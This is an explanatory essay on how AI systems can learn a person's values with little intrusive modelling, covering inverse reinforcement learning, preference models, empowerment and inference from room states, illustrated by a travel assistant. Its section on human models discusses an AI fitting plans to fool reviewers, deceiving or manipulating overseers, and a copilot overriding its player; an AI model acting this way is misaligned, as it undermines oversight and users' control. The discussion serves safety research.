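# How AI systems can learn a person's values without intrusive modelling of that person

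## What it means for an AI to learn someone's values

Value learning is AI research on systems that infer what people care about from evidence, such as their choices or their answers to questions, and then act on the result. For example, a travel assistant has to choose a trip for someone. Faster trips cost more, and the assistant has no data yet on how that person weighs speed against price.

Suppose the assistant scores every trip from 0 to 10 on speed, and from 0 to 10 on cheapness. An express train gets 8 for speed and 2 for cheapness. A night bus gets 2 and 8. The traveller's weights on the two are w = (cos θ, sin θ), with θ somewhere between 0° and 90°, and the worth of a trip to this traveller is

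r(trip) = cos θ × speed + sin θ × cheapness

At θ = 0° only speed counts, at 90° only cheapness, and at 45° they count equally. One angle is enough because only the ratio between the two weights affects which trip comes out ahead. The train suits anyone below 45°, and the bus suits anyone above. But the assistant doesn't know θ, and anything it could use to estimate it, such as past bookings or emails about holidays, also carries information about many other things.

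### Values, preferences, rewards and user models

A *value* is something a person cares about across many situations, such as security or independence. A *preference* is a ranking of particular options, such as this train over that bus. A preference may express a value, a habit or an error. Someone might book the bus because they value thrift, because they always take it, or because they misread the timetable, and the booking looks the same in each case.

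A *reward function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number. The formula above is a reward function that formally represents what the traveller wants. How well a reward function represents what someone wants is an open question in every case. A *user model* is whatever the system stores or assembles about one person to guide its decisions, which could be a single angle or ten years of receipts.

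People who build AI systems easily slip from a person's values to proxies for them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) traces this in recommender systems, where a user's desire for meaningful connection becomes engagement metrics for the recommender, then daily active users for the company, then quarterly revenue for the market. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes the assumption that makes this seem harmless, which is that preferences are values in concrete form, so a machine that matches the preferences must also match the values. That assumption is probably accurate enough for concerns like speed and price. It is less accurate for weightier ones like family duty, which people rarely weigh by choosing between two options.

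### Inference from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and the system learns behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour would maximise. According to the discussion site LessWrong, Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, partly because humans and animals have no reward function that anyone can observe directly.

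In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the set of all reward functions that would make an observed way of acting optimal. They then gave three algorithms, the last for the realistic case where the observer has only a finite record of what someone did. They also found that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour, and that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour at all. They called this problem degeneracy, and later work studies it as partial identifiability. To choose among the candidates, they used a heuristic that selects the reward function under which the observed behaviour stands out most from the alternatives. The heuristic adds no evidence that the selected reward function is the person's own.

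The travel formula has the same form as the one Abbeel and Ng proposed in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for tasks such as driving. A good driver balances many considerations but would struggle to write down how, so Abbeel and Ng treat the driver as maximising a weighted sum of known features and work from demonstrations. The assistant can do the same with past bookings. If the traveller took the train a dozen times when the bus was also available, weights with θ below 45° would explain those choices.

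An assistant can infer a traveller's values from their choice of the train over the bus if the traveller chose well, chose for themselves, and knew about both options. But an employer may have paid for the train, or the bus may leave from a part of town the traveller avoids at night. The bookings would look the same, and the assistant would wrongly infer that the traveller cares about speed.

### Inference from comparisons

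The assistant can also put two trips side by side and record which one the traveller picks. The standard tool for such data is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of picking A over B depends on the difference in reward:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When the rewards are equal the chance is 50%. As A's advantage grows the chance climbs towards 100% without reaching it.

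A traveller with θ = 30° has weights of 0.866 on speed and 0.5 on cheapness. For this traveller, the train is worth 0.866 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 7.93 and the bus 0.866 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.73. The difference of 2.20 gives a 90% chance of picking the train. The traveller picks the bus one time in ten, which the model treats as noise. For a traveller at 60°, the two values swap and the chance of picking the train is 10%.

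The assistant learns by using the formula in reverse, to infer values from choices. The traveller picks the train. Someone at 30° would do that nine times as often as someone at 60°, so this pick favours 30° by nine to one. With many picks, a system searches for the reward function that makes them all most probable, usually by minimising the average of −log P. For a single train pick, −log P is 0.11 at 30° and 2.30 at 60°. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this average the default objective for building reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method companies use to tune chatbots on people's ratings.

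Only differences in reward affect the predictions, so adding 100 to the reward of every trip changes no probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a reward model as a proxy and advises judging it by how well it predicts new comparisons and how it behaves in use, since its raw score doesn't measure absolute utility. The scale of the rewards does matter, though. Scoring the trips from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10 reduces the difference for our traveller to 0.22 and the predicted chance of choosing the train to 55%, even though the traveller hasn't changed. The scale represents how consistently a person picks the option they like better, so a modeller has to fix it or estimate it along with θ.

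The formula also rests on fairly strong assumptions, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists: preferences are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), a single number per option determines them, only differences between these numbers matter, and each comparison is independent of the others and of who is judging. The book adds that real data often violate these assumptions. A person's choices are also an imperfect measure of their values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgments that people make under instructions, in a culture and often in a hurry, and notes that a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong. If a traveller taps "train" while running late for a meeting, the choice reflects that morning's circumstances and may reveal little about θ.

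### Does a preference amount to a value?

The phrase "value learner" comes from Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, who was thinking about far more powerful systems than a travel assistant. A reinforcement learner maximises its expected reward, and Dewey argued that this goal does not match human goals, so a very capable one would often work at cross-purposes to people. His value learner starts without a fixed goal. As LessWrong's summary of the proposal explains, designers give the agent a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability that depends on what the agent has seen so far, and the agent picks the action with the highest average utility across the pool:

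expected value of an action = sum over U of P(U given the history) × U(result of the action)

For the travel assistant, the pool is the range of θ, and the train pick shifts probability towards the lower angles. Dewey requires designers to specify what counts as evidence about the utility function. Most of the difficulty lies in that requirement. Much of the privacy problem does too, because if collecting evidence takes no effort or resources, more of it can only help an ideal agent of this kind, and nothing in the definition gives the agent a reason to stop.

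Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, complains that none of these proposals satisfactorily defines human values. The closest candidate, the economist's concept of preference, is a black box that takes in the state of a person and the world and outputs a choice. Sotala grants that this is useful because economists can predict behaviour without asking for reasons, but he finds that it leaves several things out.

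Inner conflict can make a person's choices a poor guide to their values. An addict wants the drug and also wants not to want it. In a test called Less Is More, a child points at one of two trays and gets the treats from the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get two, even though they understand the rule. A learner that took the pointing at face value would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Sotala also cites research showing that wanting something and liking it are distinct processes in the brain, so a craving can drive choices that bring no enjoyment. A black-box model also doesn't explain how values change or extend to new circumstances. American law once gave landowners everything above their land to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the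 change was acceptable because landowners lost little that they cared about, which a record of their preferences without the reasons would not show.

His own definition borrows from reinforcement learning, where a *value function* estimates how much future reward a situation leads to. He proposes that human values are concepts that abstract over situations in which a person has received rewards before. The concepts pick up good or bad feelings from those rewards, and the person comes to value them for their own sake. These feelings vary with context. For example, a familiar route can feel comfortable by day but unpleasant to someone walking it alone at night.

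The idea is attractive but unfinished. Sotala says that the framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions, and that it does not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, which was the problem in the addict's case. It also has a drawback that he does not dwell on. His value learner would first map a person's sources of reward, including physical pleasures and pains, emotions and moral intuitions, and then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them. This information is far more intimate than a list of trains and buses, but finding out more about the person is the obvious remedy if preferences are too thin to stand for values.

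### One person or the average person

A developer could avoid modelling individuals by fitting one θ to everybody. Gârbacea (2026) argues against this in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. Companies average the judgments of a few thousand people into one reward signal, train language models on it, and deploy them to billions. Suppose 60% of the raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats. The model learns to be direct, and the 40% get a worse product every time. Someone who is also in the minority on formality and level of detail gets a model that doesn't match their preferences on any of the three.

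The travel example shows the effect of averaging. If 60% of travellers have θ = 30° and 40% have θ = 60°, the train wins 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58% of comparisons across the group. The single θ that reproduces 58% is about 43°, which describes someone nearly indifferent between train and bus, unlike anyone in the group. An assistant that used this θ would send everyone by train, including the 40% who would much rather have the money.

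Gârbacea also invokes Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining individual rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once. She concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply to reward models, and concludes only that every way of pooling preferences favours somebody. That seems right, and it is enough for her purpose. Her empirical evidence is narrower than her thesis. She cites gains of 15–30% for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text tasks, but a system can get better at producing text that suits a user without learning much about what the user values.

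She considers several objections. One is that preferences shift with mood and framing and are too unstable to learn from. She replies that some, such as communication style, are fairly stable, while others, such as tolerance for risk, ought to vary with the situation, and that a system should treat the two differently. Another objection is that shared standards become hard to enforce if every user gets a differently behaved system. She proposes bounded personalisation, in which style and emphasis adapt to the user but factual accuracy and safety stay the same for all. Both answers are reasonable. Her claim that personalisation is a Pareto improvement, one that helps some users and leaves nobody worse off, is harder to accept because it is based only on the quality of the service. Unlike a pooled model, a personal model needs data about the individual user, and she says later in the paper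 that this carries significant privacy risks.

### The critique of "human values"

Learning from one person settles whose values a system should learn, but not what "values" means, and research papers rarely define the term. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) started from four heavily cited papers on training models with human feedback, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept 94 that treat values as central. Two annotators read each paper and found that 79% neither define nor describe values, yet 90% treat them as measurable. Preferences stand in for values in 82%, and 91% name no particular group whose values the system should follow. Ouyang and colleagues are an exception, writing in 2022 that their procedure aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers.

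The complaint behind these figures is that the field has borrowed its picture of people from economics, in which each person has a stable utility function and reveals it by choosing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had made a similar case in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They call this picture "preferentist" and argue that preferences don't capture what values mean to the people who hold them. Smart and colleagues want researchers to draw on anthropology instead, and to treat values as formed in particular cultures and circumstances.

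All four starting papers concern learning from human preferences or feedback, so a sample of papers that cite them was likely to lean on preferences. Pairs of annotators agreed about 86% of the time on whether a paper treats values as preferences or principles, 75% on whether it defines value, and 51% on whether it treats values as fixed or changing, which is not much better than chance. The paper puts overall agreement at around 85%, but the question-by-question figures in its own table average about 70%. The finding about preferences therefore looks fairly solid for this branch of the literature, but the finding that 53% of papers treat values as static does not.

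The critique also applies to personal learning, and in one respect more strongly than to pooling. Smart and colleagues object that most of the papers look for values in individual interactions and overlook the communities where people form them. A traveller might take the slow bus because the whole family always travels together, and no value of θ would represent that reason. The sensible response, at least for a travel assistant, is to claim only that "for journeys like these, this person leans towards speed". That is enough to book a good trip, and whether it is true doesn't depend on what a value is.

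### What makes modelling intrusive

Modelling is intrusive when a system observes, infers, keeps or exposes more about a person than the task needs. A design can be assessed on each of these four points. Two assistants that arrive at the same θ and recommend the same train can differ greatly in how intrusive they are.

| Question | A narrow assistant | An intrusive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What does it observe? | The traveller's pick between two trips | Emails, bank statements and location history |
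| What does it infer? | The weight on speed against cheapness | Income, health, relationships and mood |
| How long does it keep the result? | Until the traveller has booked | Indefinitely, along with the raw records |
| Who can learn it? | The traveller | Company staff, advertisers and ticket sellers |

The first two questions need separate answers because a system can infer a lot from little information. Gârbacea warns that preferences that look innocuous, such as a taste in communication style, can reveal political views, health conditions and financial status. Even θ can reveal something private, since a value near 90° hints at a tight budget, which a ticket seller might like to know. On what a system keeps, she asks that users be able to view, correct and delete what it has learned about them. On exposure, people without permission can sometimes recover private details from a system's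 outputs.

How much an assistant needs to learn about a traveller's values depends on the options. To choose between this train and this bus, it only needs to know whether the traveller's θ is above or below 45°. The booking would be the same at 20° as at 30°, so an assistant that kept asking questions until it could tell the two apart would collect more information than it needs, even if none of the questions seemed sensitive. With fifty trips to choose from instead of two, the finer estimate may become useful.

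## Deciding whether to model the person at all

Sometimes an assistant can help without learning anything about the person. Suppose the travel assistant finds a discounted express that scores 8 for speed and 8 for cheapness. At every θ from 0° to 90°, the express does at least as well as the train and the bus, so the assistant can book it without knowing how the traveller weighs speed against cheapness. Such offers are rare, and usually a system that knows nothing about a person has no basis for choosing on their behalf. Its designers then have to decide how much of a model it needs, or whether it can be useful in some other way.

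AI safety researchers have debated whether AI should model people mostly with far more powerful systems in mind. They worry less about privacy than about what a very capable AI could do with an accurate model of people, but several of their arguments also apply to an assistant that books train tickets.

### The case against human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute urge researchers to put more effort into safe artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) that doesn't use human models. By a human model they mean roughly anything a system learns about what people want, approve of or do.

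Suppose such an AI designs the transit system for a new city. Its builders are not certain that it is safe, so they run it on invented city data and inspect the plans, which look good and come with supporting arguments. If the AI knows a lot about transit and nothing about people, the plans probably are good. If it has also learned what people approve of, it may have fitted the plans to its reviewers' judgement, so their approval is weaker evidence that the plans are good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers. As the student's marks rise, they become a worse measure of how well the student knows the subject.

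Leaving people out of the model doesn't remove this problem entirely. Builders who adjust the AI until its plans look better are also selecting for plans that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is much weaker, because it acts only when somebody revises the system, whereas an AI with a human model can optimise for approval all the time.

Ordinary programming errors are another concern. A bug that reverses the goal of a puzzle-solving AI makes it fail at puzzles, but the same bug in an AI with a detailed model of what people value may make it pursue whatever people find worst. OpenAI had a small accident of this kind while fine-tuning its language model GPT-2 on human ratings, when a code change flipped the sign of the reward. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep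 and noticed only after training had finished.

Knowledge of people also makes manipulation easier. An AI that can predict its overseers' mistakes and their reactions to what it does has most of what it needs to deceive them. And if an AI accurately represents what people care about and acts on it, outsiders can threaten those things to get their way.

Two further concerns apply mainly to very detailed models. The first is *mind crime*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the mistreatment of morally relevant beings that exist inside a computation. A simulation that predicts a person closely enough might share whatever makes a person's suffering matter. The second is unexpected agents. Because people pursue goals, a system that searches for good ways to predict them may end up with a component that pursues goals of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant expect human modelling to add only a little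 to this risk.

### How well the arguments hold up

The proposal has obvious drawbacks, which Kumar and Garrabrant concede. It is hard to say what use an AI that knows nothing about people would have, since even a perfect theorem prover does not by itself improve anyone's life. People who write down a goal tend to leave out things they care about, and the usual remedy, having the machine work out what they meant, requires a model of them. For some jobs, imitating human thought may also work best.

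Information about people also enters a system indirectly, through its tasks and environment. A transit problem is about people who travel, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever set it. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning implicitly picked up the preferences of the humans in their environment, and that predictors using what the agents had learned needed less data. The work still needs repeating in more complex environments, but it casts doubt on the assumption that a system has no user model because nobody built one.

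Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, debated the proposal with Garrabrant. He doubts that audits can be very independent. If reviewers check whether a plan suits people, a system needs some information about what suits them to pass reliably. He and Garrabrant agreed that people can judge an AI's results in physics without revealing much about themselves, but that evaluating how the AI reached those results takes human judgement at every step, and the AI learns about its overseers from that feedback. A developer who wanted no human models would therefore have to give up much of this oversight. Shah counts this against the proposal because he expects the oversight to do more for safety than the AI's ignorance would. He does favour steering AI towards tasks like physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, because he thinks the task mostly determines how much a system learns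 about people.

Garrabrant has since put his case differently. He thinks overseers might learn to tell an AI that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people, but would have far more trouble telling an AI that models people to help them from one that models people to manipulate them. This seems a better argument than the original ones, and it also applies at small scale. Anyone can verify that a stored angle holds only the relative weight of speed and cheapness, whereas no such check is possible for ten years of emails or a profile spread across a neural network's parameters.

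For a single traveller, the arguments differ a lot in strength. An assistant that knows only θ can't tailor its sales talk to the traveller, so if a trip looks good to them, it's probably because of the price and the timetable. If a bug reverses θ, someone who wanted the train gets the bus, which is annoying but easy to notice. Mind crime and unexpected agents don't arise when the model is a single angle. Manipulation remains a concern, an argument Shah also accepts, and the risk grows with the detail of the model. An assistant that has learned that the traveller dreads missed connections and spends freely after midnight could use both facts to sell them things they wouldn't otherwise buy.

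For personal assistants, the arguments favour a small model of the person over a large one. Kumar and Garrabrant reach a somewhat different conclusion, that human modelling is worth doing either very well or not at all and that designers should decide which at the outset. That may be right for an AI that could remake a city, where a half-accurate picture of people might combine the drawbacks of both options. For a choice between two trips, a crude model is good enough and also gives the assistant less to misuse.

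### An AI barred from modelling minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed an AI built to model minds only in ways its designers have approved. The AI alignment reference site Arbital describes the idea in its entry *Behaviorist genie*. A "genie" here is an AI that carries out limited orders, and "behaviorist" refers to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which avoided talk of what goes on inside people's heads. The AI's understanding of materials and machines would be unrestricted. The hope is that it could still do something important for the world while being less able to deceive its programmers, less likely to create simulations that suffer and perhaps slower to improve itself.

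The Arbital entry sketches two ways to build an AI that is limited in how it models people. In the first, the AI detects when a problem is becoming a problem about minds and hands it to a restricted set of approved models. In the second, designers build a system from algorithms they understand, prevent it from improving itself, and leave it with little ability to model people. The first design must reliably detect every attempt to model a person, which Arbital notes includes modelling anything that people have partly affected. This covers a great deal. A train timetable, for example, is the product of commuters' habits, union agreements and a minister's promises, and an AI that predicts delays well has learned something about all of them. The second design needs human monitors to approve each new subject, which is workable if the AI takes up a few subjects a week but not if it takes up one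 every second.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised two objections in the comments on the entry. He would be shocked if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for safety. He also doubts that the restriction makes the problem much easier, because an AI that is safe only until it starts thinking about people has something deeply wrong with it that will cause trouble anyway. Both objections seem strong against the original proposal. The first has grown stronger because the assistants people now use are mostly language models, which learn from text that people wrote. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves remark that an AI trained on human text and video is much more likely to develop human models than one trained in a computer-generated world.

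Neither objection rules out a modest version of the behaviorist design. A developer can't easily stop a language model from knowing about people in general, but can limit what the assistant stores about one person. For example, a travel assistant's only approved user model could be an angle between 0° and 90°. This limit makes the assistant only a little less useful, because the task requires little more information about the user.

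### Giving the person more options

An assistant can also help someone without finding out what they want, by increasing what they are able to do. Someone who walks up to a door with full hands will be glad if it opens, wherever they are going. *Empowerment* turns this into a number. It measures how much a person's actions can influence what happens next:

empowerment = the maximum, over ways of choosing actions, of I(actions; outcome)

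Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much the actions reveal about the outcome:

I(actions; outcome) = H(outcome) − H(outcome given the actions)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. With N equally likely possibilities, H is log₂ N.

Suppose a person is in a room where every move works as intended, and they can reach any of 4 places within five steps. Their actions determine the outcome, so the second entropy is 0. The first is largest when they choose actions that make all 4 places equally likely, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If an assistant opens a door to a room with 12 more reachable places, the total becomes 16 and empowerment rises to log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A second door into the same room would not increase it further. The person's actions must also affect where they end up. If a crowd carried them to one of the 16 places at random, whatever the person did, their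 empowerment would be 0.

The calculation uses the layout of the rooms and the person's range of movement, but not what the person wants. A door to a broom cupboard with 12 places to stand therefore counts as much as a door to a garden with 12.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, applied this to assistance. They train an assistant by reinforcement learning on a reward with two parts, one for general good conduct, such as avoiding collisions, and one for the person's empowerment:

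reward = general reward + c × empowerment of the person

The constant c sets how much empowerment counts. In Du and colleagues' first experiment, a simulated person on a grid heads for a goal, but heavy blocks are in the way. The assistant can move the blocks but doesn't know the goal. It estimates empowerment by simulating 1,000 random futures and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. Du and colleagues compared this assistant with others that keep a list of candidate goals and update the probability of each as the person moves. They ran 100 trials with random goals, and a trial failed if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

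| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers the goal from every space on the grid | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
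| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |

Empowerment never fails here but is slower. When the assistant has a short list of goals that includes the right one, inference is just as reliable and takes about half as many steps from the centre. The step counts leave out failed trials, which makes the inference methods that fail half the time look better than they are. In every failure, the assistant guesses wrong and pushes a block onto the true goal. The person stands next to the block and can do nothing more to reveal the goal, so both wait until time runs out. A real person would point out the mistake, so the gap between the methods is probably smaller where people can talk.

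Du and colleagues then tested real people on Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player uses three thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. Each of 20 participants practised for 25 rounds, then played 50 rounds with each of two automated copilots, in balanced order and without knowing how the copilots differed. Both copilots earned reward for successful landings but could not see where the flags were. One also earned a bonus for empowerment. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so the bonus used a rough substitute, which was how widely the final positions varied across 10 simulated random continuations.

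Players landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowering one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. In a questionnaire, they agreed more strongly that the empowering copilot made parts of the task easier. They also tended to report more control over the lander, but that difference was not significant once Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. Some players said the copilot steadied the craft but took away some of their sideways control, even though the method is meant to give people control. When Du and colleagues set c too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a hovering craft can still go anywhere, unlike a landed one.

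The copilots also used data about the player. Each kept the player's last 20 inputs, from which reinforcement learning can pick up hints about where the player is trying to go. That is very little data, but an assistant that aims at empowerment may still incidentally learn about the person's goals.

Counting end states becomes impractical in complicated surroundings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) replaces the count with a quantity that a neural network can learn. One part of the network predicts the future from the situation, the assistant's action and the person's action, and another predicts it without the person's action. The difference between the predictions shows how much the person's action mattered, and the assistant earns reward for making this difference large. Myers and colleagues call this quantity effective empowerment. It measures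 what the person's actual behaviour achieves, whereas Du and colleagues measured the most that any behaviour could achieve.

They also prove a link between empowerment and what the person wants. If their assumptions hold, the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the person's average expected reward, so more empowerment raises the lower bound on that average. The proof assumes that the person tends to choose better actions, that every state is reachable and that the assistant looks far enough ahead. It also assumes that the person is equally likely to want any state of the world, which is true of hardly anyone, since people want some states, such as being healthy, much more than others. Because the result concerns an average over possible goals, it doesn't guarantee anything for a person with a particular goal.

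With 2 blocks on the grid, the new method eventually did about as well as the older one, though it learned more slowly. With 5 or more, it did much better, and the older method did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Myers and colleagues also tried Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In the most cramped layout, their assistant scored 91, a random assistant 69, an assistant that inferred the cook's reward 39, and the older empowerment method 5. The new method clearly worked best, but the random assistant beat reward inference in two of the three layouts. Reward inference was therefore a weak baseline, and the scores are weak evidence of how empowerment compares with inference done well. The human cook and the person on the grid were also both simulated.

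Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) argues that assistants tend to finish tasks themselves when they should hand important decisions back to the person. Its method, Empower, fine-tunes a model on existing text, without user ratings. On hard coding problems, a simulated programmer succeeded 192% more often with an assistant trained this way than with one trained by ordinary imitation. That is nearly three times as often, though it could mean a rise from 10% to 29% or from 1% to 3%. The method helps privacy because it doesn't require modelling the individual programmer's wishes. But the underlying model had still learned about people in general from their writing, so Kumar and Garrabrant's worries about such models remain.

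People often want fewer options. Myers and colleagues mention a family that decides to have a child and can then holiday in far fewer places. An assistant that maximised the parents' empowerment would have a reason to talk them out of it. The travel assistant has the same problem on a smaller scale. Booking either trip rules out the other, so the assistant would prefer to hold refundable seats on the train and the bus for as long as possible, like the copilot that wouldn't land.

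If many assistants hold spare train seats to keep their users' options open, other travellers will find the train full. Myers and colleagues assume a single person in the environment, and note that choosing whom to empower needs care because power is already unequally distributed. Reversing one sign in the method would produce an assistant that reduces someone's options, which they suggest a politician could use against opponents. An assistant could instead count the empowerment of everybody affected, but then somebody would have to decide how much a bystander's options count relative to the user's, which is a judgement about values that empowerment was supposed to avoid.

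### Reading preferences from a room

Shah's own research offers another way to learn what people want without watching them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) builds on the fact that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves before a robot arrives. Suppose Alice tells a household robot to go to the purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the way. The robot has never seen Alice walk through the room, but the vase is intact, and someone who didn't care about vases would probably have broken it by now.

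This evidence can be strong. Suppose Alice has crossed the room 10 times, each time choosing between two equally short routes, one of which goes through the vase. If she didn't care about the vase, she would take the safe route half the time, and the vase would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving all 10 crossings. If she cared a lot, it would almost certainly survive. An intact vase is therefore about a thousand times more likely if she cares than if she doesn't. After a single crossing, it would be only twice as likely.

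The algorithm does this for every possible history at once. It describes each state of the room by features, such as the number of broken vases, and gives Alice a set of weights w on those features. For any w it can calculate how likely she would be to take each step, using the same exponential rule as the Bradley-Terry model but with the long-run value of each action in place of a single reward. The probability of the room as the robot finds it is then a sum over all the ways it could have come about:

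P(room now | w) = sum over histories that end in this room of P(history | w)

Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, starts with a guess at w. It works out which histories are most probable given the present state of the room, adjusts w to make those histories more probable, and repeats. The robot then acts on a weighted sum of the inferred rewards and the instruction it received.

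Shah and colleagues tested their method in five small simulated environments against two simpler ways of being careful, one that penalises any change to the features of the room and one that penalises actions that put states of the world permanently out of reach. All three methods avoided breaking the vase. In a room with a toy train running on a track, the robot that penalised change immediately stepped on the train to stop it moving. Shah and colleagues' robot left the train alone, because the train's position doesn't help explain how the room came to look as it does. In another test, their robot received no instruction, saw two apples in a basket near some apple trees, and correctly inferred that it should pick apples. When one of two batteries was gone and the train was running, it inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and used the other battery to keep it going, whereas the penalty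 methods treated using a battery as damage.

The robot also inferred that Alice disliked batteries. A wish for a running train and a dislike of spare batteries would leave the room in almost the same state, so the robot couldn't distinguish them from the evidence. The mistake did no harm here, but it would if a robot tidying a cupboard used the same weights.

In the last test, the vase stood directly in the robot's path but far from any route Alice would sensibly have taken. The robot broke it, while both penalty methods avoided it. Alice would have left the vase intact whether or not she cared about it, so its survival was not evidence either way. This happens when the robot knows where Alice started. If it treats all starting points as possible, it also considers histories in which she could have hit the vase. Similarly, an ordinary carpet looks the same whether or not people have walked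 on it, so it gives little evidence of whether they avoid it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a pristine carpet that would have shown footprints, from which a robot can reasonably infer that people have been walking round it.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for their robot to know exactly how its world works and for people to choose its features by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxed these assumptions by training neural networks to find features and to run events backwards. A simulated robot could then reproduce a skill from a single snapshot of another robot performing it. But that other robot performed the skill optimally, whereas the state of a person's home doesn't result from optimal behaviour.

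This approach to helping with less modelling still models the person. It assumes that Alice pursues rewards with occasional mistakes, and it infers what those rewards are. It doesn't need a record of her behaviour over time, so it is less intrusive than a month of camera footage. But a room can be revealing too. A bathroom shelf may show an illness, and a second toothbrush a relationship. The method also attributes everything it finds to one person, although neatly stacked dishes may reflect a flatmate's wishes and bare walls a landlord's.

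### Which jobs need a model of the person

An AI does not need a model of the user when somebody can state the goal and check the result without relying on anyone's preferences. Proving a theorem and finding the cheapest ticket for a fixed journey are examples. Parts of transit planning also qualify, since engineers can measure travel times and delays directly, but deciding which neighbourhood gets a station does not, because it depends on what residents care about.

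Empowerment suits tasks that the person will finish themselves and where giving them extra options has few drawbacks. An assistant can clear a hallway, hold a door for someone in a wheelchair or steady a drone without knowing where the person is headed. Empowerment is the wrong approach when the assistant has to choose between mutually exclusive options, when the person is too ill or too busy to use the options, or when providing them leaves other people worse off.

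The state of a room is most useful to a robot when the main risk is spoiling what people have already arranged, as when it cleans a kitchen. It is much less useful for learning about things people have never needed to protect, or wishes that have left no trace in the room, such as where they would like to go on holiday.

These methods can't settle the choice between the express train and the night bus. Neither trip is better at every θ, maximizing empowerment would keep both options open, and the traveller's flat probably contains little evidence about which one they prefer. For a single journey, the assistant can show both trips and let the traveller choose, which requires no user model. If the traveller wants the assistant to choose, on this journey and on later ones, it has to know something about θ.

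## Choosing the dimensions on which values are described

The travel assistant can learn only how a traveller weighs speed against cheapness, because its designer built the formula around those two features. The features are the dimensions of a *value space*, in which each point is one possible set of weights. If a traveller also cares about something else, the assistant will still explain their choices by speed and cheapness.

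Suppose a traveller weights speed at 0.48, cheapness at 0.64 and comfort at 0.60. The train scores 9 for comfort and the night bus 3. The train is then worth 0.48 × 8 + 0.64 × 2 + 0.60 × 9 = 10.52 and the bus 7.88, so under the Bradley-Terry model the traveller picks the train 93% of the time. An assistant that doesn't model comfort can reproduce this only with θ at about 27°, which means a clear preference for speed, although the traveller cares more about cheapness. If the traveller must then choose between the bus and a coach that is as fast and as expensive as the train but no more comfortable than the bus, the assistant would wrongly book the coach, which is worth only 6.92 to this traveller.

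More dimensions would prevent this, but each one takes more evidence to learn and records something more about the person. Designers can take the dimensions from psychology, write them for the task, or have an algorithm infer them from many people's choices. These approaches differ in how easily people can understand their own scores, how much of what people care about the dimensions cover, how much data they need, and how much they reveal about a person beyond what the task requires.

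### Values from psychology

AI researchers who want a ready-made list of values mostly use the one that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. It has ten values in four groups, which Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, summarise roughly as follows:

| Group | Value | What the person cares about |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
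| | Stimulation | Novelty and excitement |
| | Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success through competence |
| | Power | Status and control |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability |
| | Conformity | Restraint under social norms |
| | Tradition | Respect for inherited customs |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people close to them |
| | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |

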